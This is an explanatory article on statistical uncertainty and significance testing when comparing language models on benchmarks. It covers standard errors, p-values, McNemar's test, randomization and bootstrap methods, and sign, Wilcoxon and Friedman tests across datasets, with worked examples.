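# Statistical uncertainty and significance testing when comparing language models on benchmarks

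## Why a benchmark score is uncertain

Researchers and companies compare language models by giving them the same set of test questions, called a benchmark, and counting the correct answers. Two models almost never get exactly the same number right. The gap may come from a real difference in ability or only from the luck of which questions the benchmark contained. Researchers use statistical significance testing to tell these two cases apart.

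The makers of a question-answering benchmark set the correct answer to each question in advance. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which describes a ranking of models for Portuguese, reports that MMLU covers 57 topics with four options per question, and that its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, offers ten options for most questions. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the successor, counts 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. Other benchmarks ask for a short written answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and the model has to produce the right number.

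A program usually scores each answer by comparing it with a stored correct answer and recording 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Accuracy is the average of these ones and zeros, so a model with 700 correct answers out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 70%.

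### Other questions would have given another score

A benchmark could nearly always have used other questions that were just as good. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's questions as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A model that scores 70% on one sample will score a little more or less on another.

The GSM-Symbolic benchmark shows how much a model's score can vary when only the details of the questions change. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, turned each into a template with blanks for the numbers and other details, and filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 tests with the same underlying logic. Llama3-8B-instruct, a small model, answered 74% of the original questions correctly, but its scores on the new tests ranged from about 69% to about 81%. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 95% on the original questions and from about 91%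 to 98% on the new tests.

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this spread noteworthy. The blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* calculates how much spread chance alone would produce on 100 questions, and the observed ranges fall well within it. They are somewhat narrower than predicted, probably because all 50 tests share the same 100 templates. Entirely new questions would presumably have made the scores vary more.

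Sampling error is the difference between a model's score on the questions asked and its expected score on all questions of that kind. If one model got 720 answers right and another got 700, the first did better on that test, but few people care about those particular questions for their own sake. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy and performance across the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. Anyone who reads a benchmark result as evidence that one model is better at mathematics or law is making a claim about generalized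 accuracy, and that claim is subject to sampling error.

The statistics below assume that the questions are roughly a random draw from the wider population, but often they aren't. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily obtained datasets. They give the example of a benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Adding more such questions does not reduce this bias, and the standard error does not include it.

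### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For an accuracy, it follows from treating each question as the toss of a weighted coin. Suppose a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, and a benchmark has n questions whose results are independent of one another. Each result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of correct answers by n gives the accuracy, and it divides the variance by n². What remains is p(1 − p)/n, and the square root returns it to the scale of the score:

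standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so analysts use the observed accuracy instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this form of the formula for questions scored 0 or 1. The standard error is largest when a model gets half the questions right and approaches zero as accuracy nears 0% or 100%. It also shrinks as the number of questions grows, but halving it takes four times as many.

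A confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, using a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. With many independent questions, a model's possible scores form a bell curve around its true accuracy, and 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of it. The 95% interval is therefore the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a hundred teams each drew a fresh set of questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy, but no team would know whether its own did.

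For a model that scores 70%, the number of questions makes this much difference:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 61.0% to 79.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| 12,032 (the size of MMLU-Pro) | 0.4 | 69.2% to 70.8% |

### Two models, 70% against 72%

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and A gets 700 right and B gets 720. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, is a real benchmark of this size. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, added it to its main index in October 2026.

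The standard error of A's score is √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. For B it is √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000), or 1.42 points. The 95% interval is 67.2% to 72.8% for A and 69.2% to 74.8% for B, so the two overlap for most of their length.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behavior, the top-ranked model scored 40.80 (interval 39.96 to 41.64) and the second scored 39.46 (interval 38.63 to 40.29). The intervals overlap, yet the test on the difference was significant. This can happen because two independent errors are seldom both large and in opposite directions, so the margin of error for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two scores' margins.

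An analyst needs the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are independent, as they would be if each model had answered its own set of questions, Miller gives it as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For A and B, that is √(1.45² + 1.42²), or 2.03 points. Dividing the observed difference of 2 points by this standard error gives a z-score of 0.99, which means that B's lead is about as large as the typical chance error. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 points in A's favor to 6 points in B's. With two scores near 70% on 1,000 questions, the gap would have to reach about 4 points before the interval excluded zero.

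A and B answered the same questions, and a paired analysis can use this by comparing them question by question. A reader can do the unpaired calculation with only the two published scores and the number of questions.

### The p-value and the 5% convention

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B would have the same accuracy over all questions of this kind. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. For a z-score of 0.99, counting differences in either direction, the p-value is about 0.32, so two equally accurate models would differ by 2 points or more on roughly one in three sets of 1,000 questions.

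By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. The choice of 5% has no mathematical basis. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, recounts the statistician George Cobb's explanation that colleges teach the 0.05 threshold because scientists and journal editors still use it, and that they use it because their colleges taught it to them. The statement warns against treating the threshold as a line between true and false. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide nearly the same evidence.

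The p-value of 0.32 for A and B is calculated by assuming that the models are equally good, so it is not the probability that they are. It also doesn't show that they are equal. Wasserstein and Lazar note that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. A true lead of 2 points for B fits these scores perfectly, and a lead of 5 would not be surprising either.

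### Raw scores almost always produce a winner

Most readers of a results table do none of this. They just look for the higher number, and by that rule two models almost never tie.

If two models have the same true accuracy of about 70% and their results are independent, their counts of correct answers on 1,000 questions will typically differ by about 20, and the probability that the counts are equal is only about 2%. In the other 98% of cases one model scores higher, and each model is equally likely to do so. A significance test at the 5% level would wrongly declare a difference between them in about 5% of cases.

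Adding questions makes the false lead between two equally good models smaller but more common. On a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, the chance of an exact tie falls to about 0.6%, because there are more possible numbers of correct answers. With 1,000 questions, rounding to whole percentages would give the two models the same score in the table about a fifth of the time, but where the rounding falls has nothing to do with the strength of the evidence. If B really is 2 points better, A would still come out ahead on about one in six sets of 1,000 questions.

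GPT-4.1 ranks third on *SimBench* with a score of 34.55, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth with 34.52. The 0.03-point gap is much smaller than their standard errors of 0.48 and 0.43, and the test found no significant difference between them.

That ranking came with a test, but papers more often just print the highest score in each column in bold. Miller describes it as industry practice to highlight the record result this way without necessarily testing it. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for translating Swiss legal texts, bolded the highest score on each measure and underlined the second highest. It also printed standard errors and warned that "outperforms" described only the observed numbers unless it explicitly claimed significance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare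 results.

Practice has improved since, though not everywhere. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review of the available statistical tools, calls their adoption uneven, and NIST notes that some benchmark reports still omit error bars. The same company can include them in one release and omit them in another. When Artificial Analysis announced its new index in October 2026, it gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. The index combines several benchmarks, so the coin-toss formula does not apply to it directly, and readers cannot tell from the two whole numbers whether the one-point lead is more than chance. Two weeks later, the company published its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which compares copies of the same model served by different companies. This index included 95% intervals and reported that 24 of the 103 services tested scored statistically below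 Artificial Analysis' own reference copy, which is a much more careful claim than a ranking of all 103.

### Two meanings of "tie"

The word "tie" has two meanings in this field. A question-level tie is a question that both models answer correctly or both answer wrongly. A question that exactly one of them answers correctly is called discordant. A statistical tie means that a test finds no significant difference between the two models on a whole dataset. A and B are in a statistical tie by the unpaired calculation, but a large p-value does not show that they are equal.

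The models' total scores don't determine how many questions they tie on, meaning both are right or both are wrong. If A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and B answers 720, B may have got everything right that A did plus 20 more. They then tie on 980 questions, and only B got the other 20 right. At the other extreme, there may be no question that both models got wrong. They then tie on only 420 questions, with 280 that only A got right and 300 that only B did. The first pattern looks like a small but perfectly consistent advantage, and the second looks much more like noise. The unpaired calculation gives a z-score of 0.99 for both because it uses only the two totals.

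## Paired tests for two systems on the same questions (1947 to 2012)

Two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong. A benchmark that happens to contain many hard questions lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect. The unpaired calculation ignores this correlation between the scores.

Paired tests account for the correlation between two systems' results on the same questions. The standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers comes from psychological statistics. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging such a difference and pointed out that one has a chi-squared equivalent. Proportions are correlated when they come from the same people or items and tend to rise and fall together, like the shares of one class that pass two different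 exams.

### McNemar's test

The test starts from a table that sorts the questions into four groups. Here a is the number of questions that only A got right, and b is the number that only B got right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | both right | a |
| **A wrong** | b | both wrong |

A's total is the number of questions both models got right plus a, and B's total is that same number plus b. Subtracting A's total from B's leaves b − a, because the questions both got right cancel out. Questions both got wrong add nothing to either total.

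The same subtraction works for the wider population of questions. Two models, A and B, have equal accuracy on that population exactly when a question is as likely to be one that only A gets right as one that only B gets right. Under the null hypothesis of equal accuracy, each discordant question therefore favors A or B with equal probability, like the toss of a fair coin. The test ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong because they give no information about whether those probabilities are equal.

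The rest is arithmetic about coins. In a + b fair tosses, the number of heads has a mean of (a + b)/2 and a variance of (a + b)/4. B's lead, b − a, is twice the distance between b and its expected value, and doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four. The lead therefore has variance a + b and standard error √(a + b), which gives

z = (b − a)/√(a + b)

Squaring this produces the chi-squared form, which is how most textbooks print it:

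χ² = (b − a)²/(a + b)

A squared z-score follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 1.96², or 3.84. Many versions subtract 1 from the size of the lead before squaring it, giving (|b − a| − 1)²/(a + b). This continuity correction adjusts for using the smooth chi-squared curve to approximate counts, which change in whole steps.

A computer can also skip the curve and add up the coin-toss probabilities directly. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability that a + b fair tosses give the smaller of the two counts or fewer. If m is the smaller count, then

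p = 2 × [C(a + b, 0) + C(a + b, 1) + … + C(a + b, m)]/2^(a + b)

where C(a + b, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of a + b. (If the two counts are equal, p is simply 1.)

The choice of form matters when few questions are discordant. Suppose there are 7 questions that only B gets right and 1 that only A gets right. The plain chi-squared form gives a p-value of 0.034, so B's lead is significant at the 0.05 level. The corrected form gives 0.077 and the exact form 0.070, which shows that the significant result came from the approximation. With a hundred or more discordant questions, the three forms usually lead to the same conclusion.

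Appalachian State University's teaching page *McNemar's Test* describes the procedure as a form of sign test. A sign test marks each pair with a plus or a minus according to which side did better, then checks whether the two signs are equally common. With right-or-wrong answers, it leaves out the ties and compares a with b.

The paired test discards ties, the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, because they provide no evidence about which model is ahead. Many ties do show that the gap between the models is small, since a lead can never exceed the share of questions that only one model gets right. Suppose models A and B tie on 940 of 1,000 questions, B alone is right on 40, and A alone is right on 20. B leads by 2 percentage points. If the benchmark had another 9,000 questions, all of them ties, B would lead by 0.2 points with exactly the same p-value. A reader who sees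 only the p-value therefore cannot tell a useful advantage from a trivial one.

### Why 70% against 72% can be a tie or a win

Models A and B got 700 and 720 questions right out of 1,000. Here are two ways in which their answers could have produced those totals:

| | 140 discordant questions | 60 discordant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 680 |
| Only A right | 60 | 20 |
| Only B right | 80 | 40 |
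| Both wrong | 220 | 260 |
| χ² | 2.86 | 6.67 |
| p-value, chi-squared | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| p-value, exact | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 95% interval for B's lead (points) | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

In both columns, the accuracies are 70% and 72%, and B leads by 20 questions. The columns differ only in the number of discordant questions. B's lead is statistically significant with 60 discordant questions but not with 140, because a lead of 20 is rare in 60 coin tosses and quite ordinary in 140.

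Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.03 points to about 1.18 points with 140 discordant questions and about 0.77 with 60.

With the same totals, the number of discordant questions can range well beyond these two columns, from 20 to 580. The exact p-value is about 0.000002 with 20 discordant questions and about 0.4 with 580. B's lead is significant by the plain chi-squared form if at most 104 questions are discordant, which cannot be determined from the two accuracies alone.

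Two published accuracies therefore cannot show whether one model beat the other, unless the gap is so large that it would be significant for any overlap. Readers also need the question-level results or, failing that, the number of discordant questions. With that number and the two totals, they can calculate a and b and run the test by hand.

### From speech recognition to classifiers

McNemar's test reached language technology through speech recognition. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, presented two tests of whether two algorithms had significantly different error rates on the same data. They found McNemar's test most appropriate for isolated words, where a recognizer processes one word at a time and its errors are independent.

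McNemar's test assumes independent errors, but in connected speech, a recognizer that mishears one word is more likely to get the next one wrong. Ten errors in one garbled sentence are much weaker evidence than ten errors in ten separate sentences, but the test would count them equally. For connected speech, Gillick and Cox recommended a matched-pairs test that does not need independent errors. The same problem arises on language model benchmarks when several questions share a reading passage.

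*Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets* (Marcus, 1989) proposed paired tests that also use each recognizer's confidence in its answers. Confidence levels contain more information than a record of right and wrong answers, which is valuable when there are few recordings to test on.

By the 1990s, machine learning researchers had several ways of testing whether one system was better than another, and nobody had checked them all against one another. Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) compared five tests by how often each found a difference that did not exist. A learning algorithm uses training data to build a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. Dietterich wanted to know which of two learning algorithms would produce the better classifier when data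 are scarce.

Two of the five tests, McNemar's test and the test for a difference of two proportions, need only one round of training and one test set. The second is the unpaired calculation in slightly different form. The resampled t-test repeatedly splits the data at random into training and test portions, retrains both algorithms each time and analyzes the differences in error rate. The cross-validated t-test divides the data into equal parts and tests on each part once after training on the rest. The 5×2cv test, which Dietterich proposed, splits the data in half five times and, for each split, uses each half once for training and once for testing.

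Dietterich first simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate, in a setup designed to produce false positives. Each algorithm made most of its errors on a different half of the population, so whenever a random sample contained too many examples from one half, the algorithm that did better on that half appeared more accurate. Dietterich drew many random samples and counted how often each test indicated a difference.

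Dietterich next used two real algorithms, a decision-tree program called C4.5 and a nearest-neighbor method, which labels each example like the most similar one in its training data. Their accuracy differed on all three datasets, so Dietterich weakened the better one until they were equal. On two datasets, Dietterich gave the nearest-neighbor method a bad measure of similarity, and on the third, added random errors to C4.5's predictions. Any difference that a test then found was a false alarm. To measure power, Dietterich varied the amount of weakening to leave real gaps of different sizes.

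| Test | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Never above the target rate in any experiment | Slightly below 5×2cv |
| Difference of proportions | Too many in the simulation, acceptable with real algorithms | Low |
| Resampled t | Far too many in the simulation | Not measured |
| Cross-validated t | Acceptable in the simulation, up to twice the target with real algorithms | Highest |
| 5×2cv | Acceptable, apart from some simulations with wildly varying error rates | Slightly above McNemar |

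The resampled t-test was the most popular of the five in machine learning at the time, but Dietterich concluded that nobody should use it. Its repeated test sets overlap, so it counts the same evidence more than once, and adding more random splits produced even more false positives.

The unpaired test failed in the simulation for a different reason. The simulated algorithms had opposite weaknesses, so they disagreed somewhat more often than independent ones would, especially at high error rates. In this rare situation, ignoring the pairing makes a difference look more significant than it is. The same thing happens in the extreme version of the 70% against 72% example, where 580 questions are discordant and pairing raises the p-value from 0.32 to about 0.4. Real algorithms didn't behave this way. Dietterich suspected that most of them make their errors on the same borderline examples, and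 on real data the unpaired test mainly erred by missing real differences.

Dietterich recommended 5×2cv for algorithms that can be run ten times and McNemar's test for those that can be run only once. Large language models belong to the second group, since few people can afford to train one ten times. However, McNemar's test does not measure how much the result would change with different training data or a different random starting point. A significant result supports the claim that one trained model is better than the other, but a researcher needs further evidence to credit the training method.

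Dietterich called all five tests approximate. He also called his conclusions tentative, because he had used only two algorithms and three datasets. The tests with acceptable false-alarm rates had low power in the letter-recognition task, where they detected a gap of at least ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

### How similar real systems are

The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two systems' results correlate. A correlation of 0 means that one system's result on a question doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they succeed and fail on the same questions. If the two scores have equal standard errors, a correlation of r makes the standard error of their difference √(1 − r) times what it would be if the results were uncorrelated.

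Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured this correlation for programs that find grammatical relations in text, such as the subject of a verb. Two quite different methods had a median correlation of 0.38 across ten subsets of the 748 test relations, and only one of the ten values was close to zero. Yeh also made 40 comparisons between variants of a single method. All 40 correlations were positive, with 13 at 0.80 or above and 24 between 0.50 and 0.79.

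An unpaired test assumes that r, the correlation between the two systems' results, is zero. Yeh calculated that when the correlation is actually 0.50, the observed gap has to be 41% larger than in a paired test to reach the same apparent significance, and at 0.80 it has to be more than twice as large. The common use of unpaired tests was therefore hiding real improvements, especially to existing systems, because the new version behaves much like the old one.

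In the 70% against 72% example, the correlation between A and B is about 0.66 with 140 discordant questions and 0.86 with 60. Both values lie within Yeh's range for variants of one method.

### The randomization test

McNemar's test requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, but many language tasks are scored differently. A grader may give an essay 6 points out of 10, or a metric may give one score for the whole test set. Yeh recommended a randomization test for these cases. Evaluators of text-analysis systems had already used this method in the early 1990s.

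The idea is that if two systems are really no different, it makes no difference which name is attached to which output. For a score on each question, an analyst can proceed like this:

1. Subtract A's score from B's on every question and average the differences. This is the observed lead.
2. Toss a coin for every question. On heads, swap the two scores, which flips the sign of the difference.
3. Average the differences again and record the result.
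4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a lead at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

If B's score minus A's on five essays is +4, +3, +2, +1 and −1, the total is +9. The five signs can be arranged in 32 ways. Three of these give a total of +9 or more: the observed pattern, the one with all signs positive, and the one with the signs of the two 1s exchanged. Another three give −9 or less, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. The sign test gives 0.38 on the same essays because it counts only four pluses and one minus, and doesn't take into account that B's wins were mostly larger than its loss.

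When every answer is scored right or wrong, flipping the sign of a tied question's difference has no effect, because the difference is zero. Only the discordant questions, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong, can change the result. Each of their differences is equally likely to be positive or negative under the null hypothesis, so trying every pattern of signs gives the same p-value as McNemar's exact test.

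Yeh's example needed the test because it involved precision, the share of a system's reported items that are correct. Systems can report different numbers of items, so precision is not an average over a fixed list of questions. One method reported 47 correct relations and 48 spurious ones, for a precision of 49%. The other reported 25 correct and 14 spurious, for 64%. A chi-squared test, which assumes that the two methods' results are independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20.

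Yeh's randomization test shuffled the 86 items that only one of the two methods had reported. In each shuffle, a computer randomly assigned each item to one method or the other and recalculated both methods' precision. Over 1,048,576 shuffles, a gap as large as the observed one, in either direction, appeared less than 4% of the time. The difference was therefore significant, although the same outputs had earlier appeared to tie.

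The sign test can check the shuffles on this example's recall, the share of the relations that a method finds, because each relation is either found or missed. Of the 103 relations to find, both methods found 19, one method alone found 28 and the other alone found 6. The shuffles gave a one-sided p-value of at most 0.00009, and the sign test's coin-toss formula gives about 0.0001.

### The paired bootstrap

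Machine translation researchers had a similar difficulty with BLEU. This metric measures how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human reference translation. It is designed for whole test sets, and averaging the scores of single sentences does not give the score of the set, so the usual standard error formulas do not apply.

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, solved this with bootstrap resampling, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population it came from. Suppose two systems have each translated the same 300 sentences. A computer picks 300 sentences at random from those 300, putting each one back before picking the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then scores both systems on this new sample. Koehn repeated this 1,000 times and counted how often each system scored higher. If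 one system did so in at least 95% of the samples, Koehn called it better with 95% statistical significance.

The test is paired because it scores both systems on the same draw. If a draw contains many difficult sentences, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. Neither system has to translate anything again, so the test takes only the time needed to recalculate the scores.

The bootstrap simulates the random variation that comes from choosing which questions to test, while the randomization test simulates the results expected if the two systems were interchangeable. Both work with almost any metric. The bootstrap assumes that the sample is representative of the population, so it becomes unreliable on very small test sets.

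Koehn's 95% rule is also more lenient than a two-sided test at the 5% level. It is one-sided, so it corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. In the version of the 70% against 72% example with 140 discordant questions, B would lead in about 95% of the draws, right at Koehn's threshold, although McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.09. The bootstrap threshold that matches a two-sided test at the 5% level is 97.5%.

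To check the method, Koehn needed pairs of systems whose true ranking was known. Koehn trained one translation method on ten languages, each paired with English, and used 30,000 sentences from the European Parliament that existed in all the languages. The scores on all 30,000 served as the truth. Koehn then divided the sentences into small test sets and ran the bootstrap on each one. The percentages below show how often the method correctly named the better system, with wrong verdicts in brackets:

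| Source languages compared | True gap (BLEU points) | 100 sentences | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese and Danish | 0.5 | 7% (2%) | 12% (1%) | 10% | 30% |
| Spanish and Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Greek and Finnish | 5.1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across nine pairs of systems, the stated confidence was about right or slightly too cautious. When one system led in 90% to 94.9% of the draws, it was truly better 95% of the time. When it led in 50% to 59.9%, it was truly better 52% of the time.

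But those figures are averages, and most of the gaps between systems were large. Koehn explained the one wrong conclusion at 300 sentences by saying that 1 in 20 should be wrong at the 95% level, but the method does not guarantee that rate. A significance level limits how often a test finds a difference between equally good systems, and the share of wrong conclusions also depends on how large the real differences are. On 100 sentences, about two in nine significant results favored the worse system with Portuguese and Danish, while none did with Greek and Finnish. Significant results are least reliable when the systems are close in quality and the test set is small.

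Koehn also showed that the range of scores depends on how the test sentences are chosen. In blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, the Spanish system's scores ranged from 21% to 37%. When Koehn instead took 300 sentences spread across the whole collection, the range was 27% to 31%. Neighboring sentences share a speaker and a topic, so they are easy or hard together. The ordinary bootstrap draws sentences one at a time and ignores this dependence. Yeh had listed the same problem as unresolved for all the tests in the 2000 paper.

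### How large a gain has to be

By 2012, researchers had usable tests for nearly any metric, but many still judged improvements by rules of thumb about how many points counted as a real gain. In *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (2012), Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein checked these rules by running paired bootstrap tests on the outputs of many past systems and on variants of single systems, across several language tasks.

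They found that larger gains were more likely to be significant, and that a given task and test set had a rough threshold above which most gains were significant. The threshold was lower for larger test sets and for pairs of similar systems. A gain too small to be significant between systems from two different research groups could be significant between two versions of the same system.

McNemar's test gives the reason in a single expression. If a share d of n questions is discordant, the smallest lead that reaches the 5% level is about 1.96 × √(d/n). For the two levels of disagreement in the 70% against 72% example, the thresholds are:

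| Questions | 14% discordant | 6% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 4,000 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 12,032 (the size of MMLU-Pro) | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the threshold, as does cutting the share of discordant questions to a quarter. A rule such as "two points is a real improvement" can therefore hold for one pair of models but not for another on the same benchmark.

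Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, to test whether significant gains carry over to other kinds of text. A significant gain on one kind of text was a poor guarantee of improvement on another. The p-value concerns new questions drawn from the same source as the old ones. A model that is significantly better on school mathematics problems may have no advantage on engineering calculations, and collecting more school problems would not show whether it does.

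### The tests in current use

Evaluators still use the bootstrap and the randomization test. SacreBLEU, a widely used program for scoring translations, has offered both since version 2.0, according to the blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020). The post adds that the two appear to lead to the same conclusions in machine translation, so the choice between them seldom matters there. Whether researchers run either test matters more. Riezler and Maxwell (2005) noted that variants of one system often differ very little, so comparing them requires a test that can detect small differences without producing false positives.

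Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, favors paired tests because they remove the variation due to some questions being harder than others. Williams gives the corrected form of McNemar's test for comparing two finished models on right-or-wrong answers. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference between the models by its standard error, is the standard choice for scores on a continuous scale. For metrics that turn a whole test set into one number, Williams points to the bootstrap and to a specialized test for one common metric.

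Williams prefers Bayesian versions of these tests, including one of McNemar's test. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated assumption about how the models might differ and updates it with the results. This gives a probability that one model is better, which a p-value can't provide.

Many researchers still use none of these methods properly. Of five papers that Williams had recently reviewed for a leading conference, only one compared its models satisfactorily.

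## Wins, ties and losses across many datasets (2006 to 2017)

A typical results table covers a dozen datasets, and the method that leads on one often trails on another. McNemar's test can compare two methods on each dataset separately, but this produces a dozen results, many of them ties, and no rule for combining them.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) surveyed 174 papers from five years of a leading machine learning conference, all of which compared at least two methods. Depending on the year, between a quarter and a half of them used some procedure for an overall comparison across datasets. Many ran a separate t-test for each pair of methods. Others counted wins, ties and losses, and in two of the years 16% of the papers counted only the statistically significant ones.

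Demšar's alternative was to treat each dataset as one observation. The sample size is then the number of datasets, regardless of how many questions each contains, and the conclusion is about how the methods would compare on other datasets of the same kind. Demšar wrote about learning algorithms retrained on every dataset, but the tests need only one score per method per dataset, so they also work for language models on benchmarks. However, they assume that the datasets are independent.

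### Two models on 13 datasets

Suppose models C and D answer 13 benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, and on each benchmark about 100 questions are discordant. The standard error of D's lead on one benchmark is then about 1 point, so a lead has to reach about 2 points to be significant. Here are D's leads, ordered by size without regard to sign:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
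|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's lead (points) | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Tested one at a time, all 13 are statistical ties.

The sign test uses only the count of wins, which is 10 for D and 3 for C. If the models were equally good, each dataset would be a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.092. In Demšar's table of critical values, 10 wins out of 13 are enough for significance at the 5% level. The table is labeled two-tailed, but 10 is the cutoff for a one-sided test. A two-sided test needs 11 wins, which gives a p-value of 0.022.

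When two methods get the same score on a dataset, the usual sign test drops the tie, just as McNemar's test drops tied questions. Demšar preferred to split ties evenly between the two methods (ignoring one if their number is odd), because a tied dataset supports the null hypothesis. This choice can change whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. In Demšar's example, a tuned version of the decision-tree program C4.5 beat the standard one on 10 datasets, lost on 2 and tied on 2. Splitting the ties gives 11 wins out of 14 and an exact two-sided p-value of 0.057, while dropping them gives 10 wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039.

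The sign test can compare results on any scale, but it ignores the size of each lead, and Demšar judged it too weak to be generally useful. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar recommended for comparing two methods, takes some account of size. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, as in the table above, and adds up the ranks for wins and losses separately. D's three losses have ranks 1, 4 and 6, which total 11, and its wins total 80. If the models were equally good, each rank would be equally likely to belong to a win or a loss. Of the 8,192 possible patterns of wins and losses, only 55 give the losses a total of 11 or less. Doubling that share to allow for either model being ahead gives a p-value of 0.013. The result is significant because D's losses were mostly small.

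Demšar also compared the tests on real algorithms by repeatedly drawing ten datasets from a collection of forty. The Wilcoxon test found a significant difference more often than the t-test in almost all cases. Because nobody knew which algorithms truly differed, the experiment could not show how many of those findings were correct.

### Several methods at once

A comparison of seven methods has 21 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce some false positives. For this case Demšar recommended starting with the Friedman test, which asks whether there is any difference among the methods at all. It ranks the methods on each dataset, giving 1 to the best, and averages each method's ranks. With k methods, N datasets and an average rank R for each method, the statistic is

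χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If all the methods were equally good, their average ranks would be close to one another and the statistic would be small.

Demšar applied the Friedman test to four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. The standard version had an average rank of 3.14, the two versions with one setting tuned had 2.00 and 2.89, and the version with both tuned had 1.96. The test statistic was 9.28, and the result was significant after a standard refinement of the test.

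To find out which versions differed, Demšar compared every pair with the Nemenyi test, which required a gap of 1.25 in average rank. The largest gap was 1.18, so although the data showed that some difference existed, the test could not identify which pairs differed. Ranking more models takes more comparisons and so needs a stronger correction. A researcher who had planned only to compare the three tuned versions with the standard one would have needed three comparisons instead of six. With a correction for three comparisons, two of the tuned versions were significantly better than the standard one.

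### Should small wins count?

Demšar argued against counting only significant wins and losses. The practice is meant to exclude random wins, but a significance test cannot separate those from real ones. Suppose one algorithm beats another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could plausibly explain any one of these wins but not all 1,000, yet a count of significant results would record 1,000 ties.

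The number of significant wins also depends heavily on dataset size. If D's true lead were 0.8 points on every benchmark, a test on 1,000 questions would detect it about one time in eight, so D would typically get one or two wins and 11 or 12 ties. With 16,000 questions per benchmark, most of those ties would become wins, even with the same two models. This affects any study that reports such counts, including a later study of medical language models.

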